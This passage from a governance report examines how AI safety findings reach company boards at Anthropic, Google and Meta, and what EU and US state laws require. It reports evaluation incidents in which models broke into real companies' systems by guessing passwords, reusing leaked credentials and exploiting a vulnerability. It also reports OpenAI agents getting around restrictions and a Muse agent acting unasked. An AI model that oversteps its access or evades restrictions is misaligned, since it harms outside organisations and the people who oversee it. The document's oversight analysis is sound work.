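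The founders' power comes from another special share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast those votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which relays Reuters' reporting on an early copy of the filing. Four founders can therefore outvote all the public investors together.

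Stokel-Walker reports that the prospectus gives the trust four of the seven board seats. One of them may be less secure than the others. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust fills three seats directly and nominates the seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal. Head Topics is an aggregator that rewrites other outlets' stories, so the detail needs some caution. Still, thezvi also found one of the trust's seats "trickier", and Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. If the account is right, the trust can't form a majority against the founders without their agreement.

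The trust may also lack the final say over its own powers. In 2023 Anthropic described "failsafe" provisions under which a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust without its consent. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Once most of the founders have left, their special share disappears and the trust becomes much stronger.

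### Electing directors and stopping a release

If the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic plans to release a model on Friday, and they think the safeguards are too weak, they can advise Amodei to wait. They can also ask for an external review, but reviewers have 30 days to comment and the policy doesn't require Anthropic to delay the release for their comments. If the release depends on a marginal risk analysis, the trustees can refuse to approve the report. Otherwise, their strongest power is to replace directors.

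The trustees would first have to agree on which directors to remove, find replacements, and perhaps obtain the nominating committee's consent for one of them. The new directors would then have to read the evidence, meet and win a vote before they could order a delay or dismiss the chief executive, whom the trust itself can't dismiss, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. By then the model might have been public for weeks. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release directly.

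The power to elect directors is more effective before a dispute arises. A director elected by the trustees may listen to them long before then, and may ask harder questions about a launch date. Anthropic meant the trust to work this way, and expected the trustees to concentrate on long-range issues and stay out of day-to-day decisions. The five trustees had other careers and could hardly examine every model.

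But Anthropic also expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence", even though in most cases the policy gives release decisions to the chief executive and the officer. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he hadn't seen any explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on releases. Directors can presumably still give management orders, as the directors of any company can, but only if they learn of the release in time.

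The choice of trustees affects how useful the advice is. The first five included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI foundation's board. By April 2026 the trust was down to three members, with backgrounds in global health, national security and law. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, had joined, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs followed in October. They could plausibly judge whether an institution is managing a large risk well. Thezvi complains that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees without AI safety expertise can still commission someone who has it, which makes their right to request an outside review more valuable.

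### The board as an independent third line

In 2024 an Anthropic employee publicly described the board, supported by the trust and outside partners, as the third line in the three lines model, the one that checks everyone else's work. He wrote that it gave an independent view of key safety decisions and was ultimately responsible for approving releases of new frontier models. A critic called this account misleading.

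The description was too generous to the board of the time. Its members were two executives, an investor and one other director, so it could hardly check management independently. The later rules also do not support the claim about approving releases.

Today's board fits the description better because the trust has chosen several outside directors and the safety committee has no executives on it. But outside directors can act as a third line only if they have evidence that management hasn't selected, and a Risk Report is management's account of its own work, even with the staff's objections attached. The external reviewers come closer to a third line than the board does, because they read the evidence themselves and can publish their disagreements.

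### The evaluation incidents of 2026

Starting in April 2026, Anthropic's models breached outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July, at least twelve weeks after the earliest breach, and disclosed the breaches on 30 July. A better escalation rule could have shortened only the time between someone at Anthropic noticing a breach and the halt.

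An incident does not trigger any of the routes in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Risk Reports come out on a schedule, and the separate analyses depend on how capable or risky a model is. An employee could have used the reporting channel, but a badly configured test is not obviously a breach of the policy. The trustees' briefings cover capability tests, so the subject could have come up at the next one. Between April and July, Anthropic revised the policy four times, changing the rules on briefings, outside reviews, thresholds and redactions, but it didn't add a deadline for telling the board or the trust about an incident.

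Such a deadline could exist in another document, because Anthropic covers some legal requirements separately. Without one, directors depend on a manager deciding to call them. The breaches were public by 30 July, so directors and trustees could have read about them then. If staff had been required to tell the safety committee within a day of learning that a model had entered a real organisation's system, they would have had to call by 24 July, assuming the breaches were the reason for the halt.

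Anthropic's next Risk Report has to describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards the company reported earlier. If those safeguards included the isolation of its tests, the report should explain how the isolation failed. That would help directors judge whether the repairs were adequate, but it could reach them months after they had to decide whether testing should resume.

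## Google and Meta: several model-building units under one listed parent

Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both trade on the stock market and, like Microsoft, have more than one unit working with advanced models. Alphabet's directors also oversee advertising, video and phones, and Meta's oversee Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, whereas Anthropic's directors oversee a company that does little besides build AI models. Google and Meta each have a single frontier safety framework. Meta's names the executive who decides whether to release a model, while Google's leaves the decision to an unnamed "governance function".

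### The units at Google

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory, with Google Brain, a team from Google Research. Google Research remained a separate group. Product divisions use Gemini to build applications such as the AI agent in the Chrome browser.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes separate reviews for models and applications. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. Applications go through the company's launch software, central reviews by risk experts, and several forums for particular kinds of application. This division is sensible because it makes sense to test for weapons knowledge when reviewing the model and to test a payment button when reviewing the product.

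Some findings concern both the application and the model. When Google let Gemini carry out tasks in Chrome, it added a second AI model, the User Alignment Critic, which can veto actions that don't match what the user asked for. If Chrome's testers found that hidden instructions on a web page could get a harmful action past the critic, the Chrome team could repair the critic and launch. But if Gemini itself had become more likely to follow such instructions, other products that use it would probably have the same weakness, and Google DeepMind would have to fix the model. Google's description of the forums doesn't include a step for sending a finding from an application review back to the people who approved the model.

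Google says its researchers described a harder version of this problem in December 2025. In this possible future, no single AI system is especially powerful, but a network of specialised agents can do together what none of them could do alone. The researchers recommended safeguards for the whole network as well as for each model. Even careful reviewers would have trouble spotting this kind of danger if they looked at one launch at a time.

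### What an alert threshold does

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) is built around "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google has set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. Version 3.1 added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for risks that are significant but not severe. One of these covers models with enough situational awareness and ability to avoid basic oversight that Google can't rule out their undermining human control.

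Google sets an alert threshold below each critical level, low enough to give a warning before a model can reach that level unnoticed between two full assessments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would reach the critical level for cyberattacks at a score of 80 on some test, and that new versions gain about 5 points between assessments. An alert threshold of 75 would be just low enough, and 70 would leave some margin. If progress sped up to 12 points, even a threshold of 70 could miss a model that scored 69 at one assessment and passed 80 before the next. To allow for this, Google may test more often or move the threshold under its framework when models improve faster.

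When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff have to assess how close it is to the critical level, analyse the risk and prepare a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, but it can also consist of raising the alert threshold if staff judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This option is reasonable because a test may turn out to be easier than its designers thought. But people under pressure to launch will also be tempted to raise a threshold the model has just reached, so somebody outside the team should see each case. The framework doesn't reserve the decision to raise a threshold for anyone in particular.

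Google's rule for modified models has some advantages over OpenAI's, because Google checks whether a model's abilities have increased, while OpenAI's rule depends on somebody having reason to believe they have. After a round of further training, Google staff compare the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size. They repeat the full assessment if the model has meaningfully improved and the improvement could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Google DeepMind also tries to test models with the tools and extra computing power that people will probably use with them, which should catch some of the danger that a product team would add later. It is unclear whether a product division that trains Gemini further for its own purposes has to request the comparison.

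For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires a finding of acceptable residual risk before external deployment but not before internal use. It reasons that background checks and access limits already deal with employees who might misuse a model. That may be right about employees, but it doesn't cover a model that attacks something by mistake while following a tester's instructions. Google does assess high-risk internal use of models that reach the capability levels for misalignment or automated research.

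### Who approves the risk at Google

Under the framework, Google can externally deploy a model that has reached one of the levels only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the residual risk acceptable. For critical levels, this body also considers a safety case. It can waive the full assessment for low-risk deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers. At least once a year, Google reviews the framework and its adherence to it, and "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the results.

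The framework doesn't make clear whether Alphabet's board is among the bodies that receive that annual check of adherence. A director would find the check useful, especially if it covered every unit. The framework's governance section is a single paragraph, in which Google states that it has clearly defined responsibilities at all levels and has escalation procedures. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section "thin" and says the policy still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

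An earlier version, from February 2025, was more specific, naming three bodies that might review and approve a response plan: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Two belonged to the unit that built the models and one to the wider company, so even then it mattered which of them received a plan. The councils may well still do this work. Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum is presumably the "governance function" for a release, but the framework doesn't mention it, so an employee relying on the framework alone wouldn't know whom to contact.

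Google's AGI Futures Council brings together senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. It advises management and the board on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work). Google lists safety and security among the council's subjects, along with scientific projects, international standards and the spread of AI's benefits.

Sitting on the council gives at least some directors regular contact with AI safety, and a director who has spent a year discussing it will ask better questions about a bad test result. But the council only advises on long-term matters and doesn't approve anything. It is poorly suited to receiving urgent findings, such as a test showing that a new Gemini model could help someone make a nerve agent. The directors on the council would also have to pass on what they heard to the rest of the board.

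Neither the framework nor Google's description of its forums assigns AI risk to a committee of Alphabet's board. A committee may still be responsible, since listed companies normally assign such duties in committee charters and describe them in the annual proxy statement to shareholders. But the omission matters because staff who discover something dangerous use the safety framework, and they are unlikely to look up a committee charter to find out which directors should hear about it.

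### Meta's teams and its chief AI officer

Meta has put most of its model-building into one division. Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs* lists four teams there: TBD Lab, the older research laboratory FAIR, a group for products and applied research, and an infrastructure group. Meta's other product teams also use AI in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the advertising business. Meta released the division's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a revised framework and a safety report on the model.

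Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* applies to the whole company and covers catastrophic risks in three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Staff test a version of the model without safeguards, and the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk then rate its risk. A model is "high" if its deployment could substantially contribute to one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has worked out with experts. It is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could do so, or if its deployment would make such a scenario possible for the first time and no safeguard could prevent that. Meta may deploy a high or critical model only after safeguards have brought the risk down to "moderate or lower".

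Meta's chief AI officer oversees all testing and adding of safeguards. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) identifies Wang as the chief AI officer. The director of alignment and risk works under him and runs the assessments, the published reports and the updates to the framework. Meta therefore has one identifiable person responsible for risk across all the units that build advanced models, while the published policies of Microsoft, OpenAI and Google identify no such person. Wang would still be accountable for a problem if FAIR and TBD Lab each thought the other was dealing with it.

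The arrangement's obvious weakness is that Wang also leads the division that builds the models. The European code of practice would have an executive from outside that division monitor his risk work. At Meta, the person closest to that role is the director of alignment and risk, who reports to Wang. The framework requires Wang to give the director enough staff, money and computing power, but if he didn't, the director would have to complain to him.

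The framework is also inconsistent about who can approve a release. Under its description of the decision, the chief AI officer or the director can approve one, but under its section on accountability, the chief AI officer must. This is probably loose drafting, but it would matter if the chief AI officer and the director disagreed.

### How Meta's rules deal with several teams

Some of Meta's rules suit a company with many product teams. One covers "controlled deployments", in which a small percentage of users get a new model before everyone else. If the model is likely to be more capable in a dangerous area than earlier ones, Meta has to make a preliminary assessment before the trial starts. Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 on Bing users in India was a trial of this kind, and a written rule would have made it much harder to argue that no review was due.

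Another useful rule is that when Meta assesses a model's residual risk, it takes into account test results and reported incidents from other relevant models. If one team's agent broke out of its test environment in June, the reviewers of a second team's model in July should therefore hear about it, provided the first team reported it.

When a team makes a small change to a model, the new version normally inherits the old one's rating and needs at least equivalent safeguards, so a product team can't avoid the safeguards by claiming to have built something new. But the rule explicitly covers changes that increase a dangerous ability, provided they are "non-material". A model rated just below "high" could go through three such changes and still keep its old rating. Meta requires a new published report once changes materially increase the relevant abilities, so someone has to compare the latest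 version with the original, not just with the previous version.

Other harms depend on which product a model goes into. In July 2026 Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, and let people use it to alter public Instagram photos without asking the people who had posted them. Fortune (2026) reported that many Instagram users were outraged. This was nowhere near a catastrophe, and the framework wasn't meant to prevent it. Meta's separate risk review, which covers all launches, should have prevented it. The episode still illustrates how two units can create a problem together, since neither an image generator nor a collection of public photos would have caused the same complaint alone.

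Meta describes its general approach as a "Lines of Defense" model, similar to the three lines model. An internal governance function periodically reviews how the company manages risk and checks whether product teams comply. This could give directors information that Wang hasn't selected, but the framework doesn't specify who the function reports to. It is a real check if it reports to the board or to an executive outside the AI division, but not if it reports to Wang, because it is then part of his management.

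Staff reports have a clearer destination, but it is a poor one. Meta is developing a protocol that will let employees report breaches of the framework, or a specific and substantial danger to the public, confidentially or anonymously. Every report will go to Wang, his director of alignment and risk, and the internal governance function, so an employee who thought Wang had approved an unsafe model would be sending the complaint to him. Anthropic at least requires that a board director be among the recipients when a report concerns its responsible scaling officer. Meta promises protection against retaliation, but some people would rather not rely on that promise.

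### What Meta's directors are there to oversee

Meta's framework has only one sentence about the board, stating that it "provides oversight of the company's product and regulatory compliance". Like Google's framework, it doesn't name a committee, though a charter or proxy statement may. Overseeing compliance is a narrower task than overseeing risk. A model can comply with every regulation and still be able to help someone attack a power grid, because regulators haven't written detailed rules about most such dangerous abilities.

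The framework leaves managers some decisions that the board might want to make. Meta can continue developing a critical model only once safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower", but the framework gives the board no role in judging whether they have. Meta also has to protect such a model against theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable". The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk supervises the decision about how much to spend on this protection, which is a question of risk appetite.

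Directors who objected to a release would find it hard to stop if Mark Zuckerberg wanted it. He is Meta's chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of the shareholders' votes, so he can in effect decide who the directors are. Independent directors can still ask for evidence, put objections in the minutes or resign, all of which a chief executive would rather avoid. But Zuckerberg's control makes it especially important that unfavourable safety findings reach him personally.

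Under Amazon's framework, unlike Google's or Meta's, reports of a crossed threshold go to the chief security officer and legal counsel as well as to the head of model development. METR counted xAI's policy among the twelve with an accountability commitment, but that category is too broad to show who at SpaceX, which now owns xAI, would decide on a release.

### A contractor's error in several companies' tests

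Google and Meta also send models to outside testers, so a finding can begin at a company they don't run. In 2026 both had incidents at the same contractor, Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv. Irregular measures how well an AI model can hack by building simulated networks of fictional companies and asking the model to retrieve information from them. The simulations in these incidents should have been offline, but a set-up error connected them to the internet.

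In May, a fictional company in one of these tests had the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*, which relays The Wall Street Journal. In two other tests, Gemini searched the web, found other companies' login details in public repositories and used them to enter those companies' systems. Google says the model stopped in all three cases.

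In Meta's incident, Muse Spark 1.1 "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to a spokesman quoted in Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* adds an allegation from The Information that the model also altered the other company's internal environment. Irregular told Google and Meta about their incidents, and says it informed all the affected laboratories in late July.

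| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | May | No date in the first public statement |
| Company learned of it | Late July | Late July |
| Company confirmed it publicly | 18 September | 5 August |
| From learning to confirming | At least 7 weeks | About 2 weeks at most |
| Press report that came first | The Wall Street Journal | The Information |

Meta appears to have been much faster than Google, but The Information had published its report earlier on the same day as Meta's statement, so nobody can tell how long Meta would otherwise have waited. Meta told Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that it would issue a full retrospective. Ball (2026) complained in *This Week In AI Docs* in mid-September that the retrospective had only fifteen words on the website Meta's model had breached.

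Reporters quoted Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, and a Meta spokesman. In the quoted statements, neither said which executives Irregular had contacted or whether anyone had told the directors. Since Adkins described the response, a reasonable guess is that Google's security team handled the matter. If so, the finding may have gone through a security route rather than the forum that approves Gemini releases, much as OpenAI treated the Medicare breach as a software flaw.

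Google did not announce the incident. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), it thought an announcement was unnecessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, gives Google's reason as the lack of damage to the three companies. Google also says it made sure the companies knew, notified the authorities and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. These are the most important steps after such an incident, and a company can take all of them without a press release.

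The claim that the safety checks worked is only half right. Gemini's training apparently worked, since the model stopped when it realised it had entered a real company, but the test's isolation had failed to keep it out. Google didn't treat the behaviour as misalignment, according to TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test*, which is fair because the model thought it was doing its assigned task. But an incident that reveals little wrong with a model can still reveal a serious problem with the company's tests. A director would want to know that nobody told Google for about two months that its model had been inside three other companies' systems.

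Nothing in Google's framework would clearly have escalated the incident. The alert thresholds depend on how capable a model is, and a model that guesses a password or finds one online hasn't necessarily shown a new ability. Google DeepMind uses information about incidents to update its assessments, and material changes to a safety case go to the governance function. The incident would not have reached that function by this route if Google concluded that it changed nothing about Gemini's risk. Under Meta's framework, a major incident should lead to a prompt update of the published report on the model if it materially alters the earlier risk assessment. That is a better trigger, but someone at the company still has to decide whether the incident counts as major.

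### Who owns a risk at a contractor

Meta attributed its incident to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Anthropic, whose models breached three organisations in Irregular's tests, described a misunderstanding between itself and the contractor. If the cause was only a mistake by Irregular, Irregular can correct it. But if each side believed the other had checked the internet connection, correcting this one environment won't prevent the next misunderstanding, and the developer has to change how it commissions tests.

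Meta's framework makes it fairly clear who owns a contractor's test. Wang oversees the entire evaluation process, including tests run by contractors. Irregular can be responsible for building the environment correctly, but Wang would still be responsible for choosing the contractor, asking for proof that the environment was closed, and stopping other tests if it wasn't. Google's framework also provides for outside evaluators but doesn't name an owner.

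The developer should own the risk of an outside test, even though Irregular, the contractor, knew its own systems. Owning the risk doesn't mean checking every detail of the setup, since a developer that did so might as well run the test itself, and outside testing is valuable partly because the developer doesn't control it. But the developer can decide whether to pause a model's release and can examine tests at other contractors, and a contractor can't do either. A contractor also depends on its customers and may hesitate to report its own mistake to them, so the developer's contract should require the tester to report any contact with a real system within a day to a named executive outside the team that ordered the test.

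Such a clause helps only if somebody notices the breach. According to Antena 3, Irregular reported the May incidents to Google after learning that OpenAI's model had entered Hugging Face's systems. If Google had received the records of the tests in May, its staff could have noticed the real companies' addresses in them. If it received only scores, it depended on Irregular to spot them. Requiring the contractor to hand over full records would give the developer a chance to find what the contractor had missed.

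Irregular could also see incidents at several developers, while each developer could see only its own and might have regarded it as bad luck. The same set-up problem affected Anthropic, Meta and Google, and a person familiar with the matter told Griffin and Metz that an OpenAI breach had occurred in the same evaluation. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* quotes Irregular's argument that Google's case was the same issue and not "a materially separate incident". The cause was the same, but the three companies that Gemini entered were separate victims, and Google's directors are responsible for Google's part whatever happened elsewhere.

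### Muse: a delay, a late repair and staff complaints

On 15 September Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had also delayed a product, Muse, by several months to work on safety and security (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Muse is a personal AI agent, separate from the Muse Spark models, though some reports confuse them. Zuckerberg was arguing against calls for an industry-wide slowdown, and he presented the delay as part of Meta's normal work, without asking other companies to do the same.

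A delay of several months must have been expensive, so it is good evidence that safety concerns can change a launch date at Meta. It is weaker evidence that the formal process works, because Zuckerberg didn't describe the finding that led to the delay or say who decided on it, and he had a reason to present his company as careful. The concern might have come from Wang's reviewers or the security team, or it might have come from Zuckerberg's own use of the product, in which case nobody had to report a finding to him.

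A smaller case is better documented. On 2 September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in the reasoning modes that earlier versions already had, and held back a new "max" mode until it had finished additional safety testing (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). Customers got most of the product on time, while testers had longer to examine the part most likely to show new abilities. Managers will probably agree to a partial delay more readily than to a full one, which makes it a useful option to present along with a worrying result.

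The months of extra work on Muse didn't remove every problem. On 5 October, Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that a flaw could have let a user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. A "VM escape" is a way out of a virtual machine, the isolated software environment in which a program like Muse runs. Meta fixed the flaw before the launch, so in the narrow sense the process worked. But finding a serious flaw that late suggests that others may remain, and somebody had to decide whether to launch on schedule anyway. That decision would have been worth a call to a director, even with the flaw fixed.

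Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (18 November 2026) reports that after the launch, employees wrote internal posts about things Muse had done without being asked. They worried that it might be mixing up conversations between accounts and exposing private data. Meta's framework does not count a leak of private conversations as a catastrophe, so its triggers may never apply to one. But an agent that acts without instructions is a small example of the loss of control that the framework does cover, and reviewers of the next Muse Spark model ought to hear about it.

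An internal post is an easy way to raise a concern, and colleagues who have seen the same fault can add their own examples. But nobody is assigned to act on a post by a deadline, so hundreds of people may read it and each assume that someone on the Muse team is dealing with it. Meta could keep the advantages by requiring the director of alignment and risk to collect these posts every week, assign each credible one to a named person, and send the board a count of those still open.

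## What laws and the White House accord require boards to be told

The escalation routes at Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are mostly company policies, which managers can rewrite, and few of them require anyone to contact a director. Governments have begun to add duties through the European Union's code of practice and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. In September 2026 the White House added an accord, which six companies signed voluntarily. The state laws define a developer's duties to the government far more precisely than its staff's duties to its directors. The accord gives directors a prominent role but sets no deadline for telling them about a finding.

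### Four responsibilities in the European code

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm from those models' capabilities. The Code of Practice is one way to meet that duty, but companies may choose another, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these providers, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

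Commitment 8 in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides responsibility for systemic risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

A company meets the code's provision on oversight if it gives the job to a specific board committee, such as the risk or audit committee. Ownership falls to the heads of research and product development and the managers under them, who also manage the response to serious incidents. At least one executive outside those businesses, perhaps a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring. Assurance means giving the overseers evidence that the whole process is adequate. The code suggests a head of internal audit for this, with help from outside auditors where appropriate.

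Under this arrangement, if a company's research laboratory trained a model and its phone division adapted it, the head of research and the head of phones would each own the risks their own work creates. Someone below the head of phones would own the risks of the voice assistant. None of the other four instruments comes as close to requiring a risk owner in each unit.

It is still not a strict requirement. A company that fills these posts can presume that it complies, but it may divide the responsibilities differently if that suits its structure. It may also give oversight to another "suitable independent body", such as a council, which doesn't have to include any directors.

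A signatory must describe in its framework how it has allocated responsibility, and must notify the AI Office of that framework. A regulator could therefore ask why no one is responsible for the phone division, even if the public never sees the allocation.

The code also requires quick evaluations during development, at trigger points that each company chooses and justifies. *Safety & Security Chapter*, the text as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, includes among its examples changes in who can use a model and in what the model can access. Both may change at once if the laboratory lends its model to the phone division. A well-drafted trigger would prompt an evaluation at that point, even if nobody had retrained the model.

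For serious incidents, Commitment 9 sets deadlines that start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The AI Office should receive a first report within two days for a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The drafters wanted companies to keep records before anything goes wrong, because the relevant information is often "dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they notice an incident. Information about the shared message board at OpenAI was dispersed in this way, because different teams noticed the board at different times.

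None of these deadlines applies to telling directors. The committee that oversees risk has to hear about incidents to do its job, but each company decides how and when to tell it.

### SB 53: governance that the company defines for itself

*California SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

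A large developer has to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, the company's internal governance practices for making sure staff carry out its safety processes. It must also cover catastrophic risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes the required framework as "enterprise-wide", so a company with several units can't publish one that covers only its laboratory.

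The law doesn't specify what "internal governance practices" must include. It doesn't require the framework to mention the board, set conditions for informing directors, or name who is responsible for each unit.

The law makes a precise promise riskier than a vague one, and a company's lawyers are usually the first to notice this. Suppose a company states in its framework that its head of safety will call the chair of the board's safety committee within 24 hours of any critical rating. If the call comes three days late, the company has broken its own framework and may face a civil penalty of up to $1 million. A rival that states only that it has clear responsibilities and escalation procedures would be much harder to catch in a violation.

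A single statutory escalation route would probably fit at least one company badly, since Anthropic has a trust, OpenAI has a foundation and Meta has a controlling shareholder. That is a reasonable case for leaving governance open, but the legislature could have avoided the problem by requiring each company to state its own trigger and deadline for telling directors.

### The anonymous channel and the quarterly report

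SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company if they believe in good faith that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The law also protects these employees from retaliation for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

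The person who made the report gets a monthly update. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. PRIA's summary of the bill's effects, *California SB 53*, also lists this duty. Directors therefore have a legal right to hear about concerns that managers have looked into and dismissed.

If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This exception is useful but limited, because the company may still choose to share the report with them. Meta's planned protocol sends every staff report to its chief AI officer, so that officer could receive a report accusing them of wrongdoing, and this might still be lawful.

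The anonymous reporting channel is also only required to cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A tester in the laboratory would qualify, but an engineer in the phone division who sees a model do something alarming might not. A company can open its channel to everybody and would be sensible to do so.

The danger must also amount to a catastrophic risk, which under the law involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Bing test in India would have fallen far short of that threshold. But an employee who learned today that a team had skipped a review promised in the company's published framework could report it as a breach of the law without having to show that the model was dangerous.

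### What California counts as an incident

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, loss of control over a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which can apply even when nobody is hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

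On this definition, the attack on Hugging Face may not have been a reportable incident. It injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they were taking a test, ExploitGym, that was meant to bring out hacking, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exception applied. Others could reply that ExploitGym was meant to provoke attacks on its own targets, not on OpenAI's network. Either way, a break-in at another company does not by itself trigger California's reporting deadline.

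The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) also requires reports that don't depend on an incident. According to the bill's summary, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they tell the office of another reasonable schedule. These reports can cover models that haven't been released to the public. SB 53 doesn't require developers to give the same reports to their directors.

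### New York and Illinois shorten the clock

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state. It adds little for directors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the act has no whistleblower provisions, so it has no counterpart to California's quarterly report. A director of a company subject only to New York's law would depend entirely on the company's own rules.

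Illinois's SB 315 "largely tracks" the other two state laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). It also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a state agency and the attorney general. The 72 hours begin once the developer has learned enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An imminent risk of death or serious injury again shortens the limit to 24 hours.

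That starting point matters a great deal for a company with several units, because one unit will usually have the facts first, and courts often treat what employees learn in the course of their work as something the company knows. A company would be taking a risk if it waited for its legal department to finish an inquiry before it began counting the time. If a finding spent one day with each of four managers on its way up, the company would miss the deadline before a lawyer had read it.

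The state deadlines therefore put indirect pressure on internal reporting. The phone division needs a way to reach whoever files reports within hours, and that person needs the authority to ask the laboratory what it knows. Once such a route exists, adding a director to it takes almost no extra work, but the laws don't require it.

Illinois requires an anonymous channel, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. California's SB 53 already contains both duties, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois requirement as an advance on California. Illinois may be slightly weaker here, because California's text requires the company to share the reports and responses, whereas a summary lets someone in management decide which details matter.

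The main new requirement in Illinois is an independent audit, which California and New York do not require. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later, the company must hire a third party every year to check its compliance. Illinois also has rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report. The company must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

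According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit covers compliance with the act's framework requirements, which include internal governance and the risks of internal use (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An auditor could therefore take ten findings from the phone division and ten from the laboratory, and check whether each reached its intended recipient. This would probably reveal more about escalation than interviewing executives.

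The auditor can only hold a company to what its framework contains, though. If a framework describes in detail how findings reach the head of safety but has only one sentence about the board, the auditor can certify the process up to the head of safety and will have little to check beyond that.

### The White House accord

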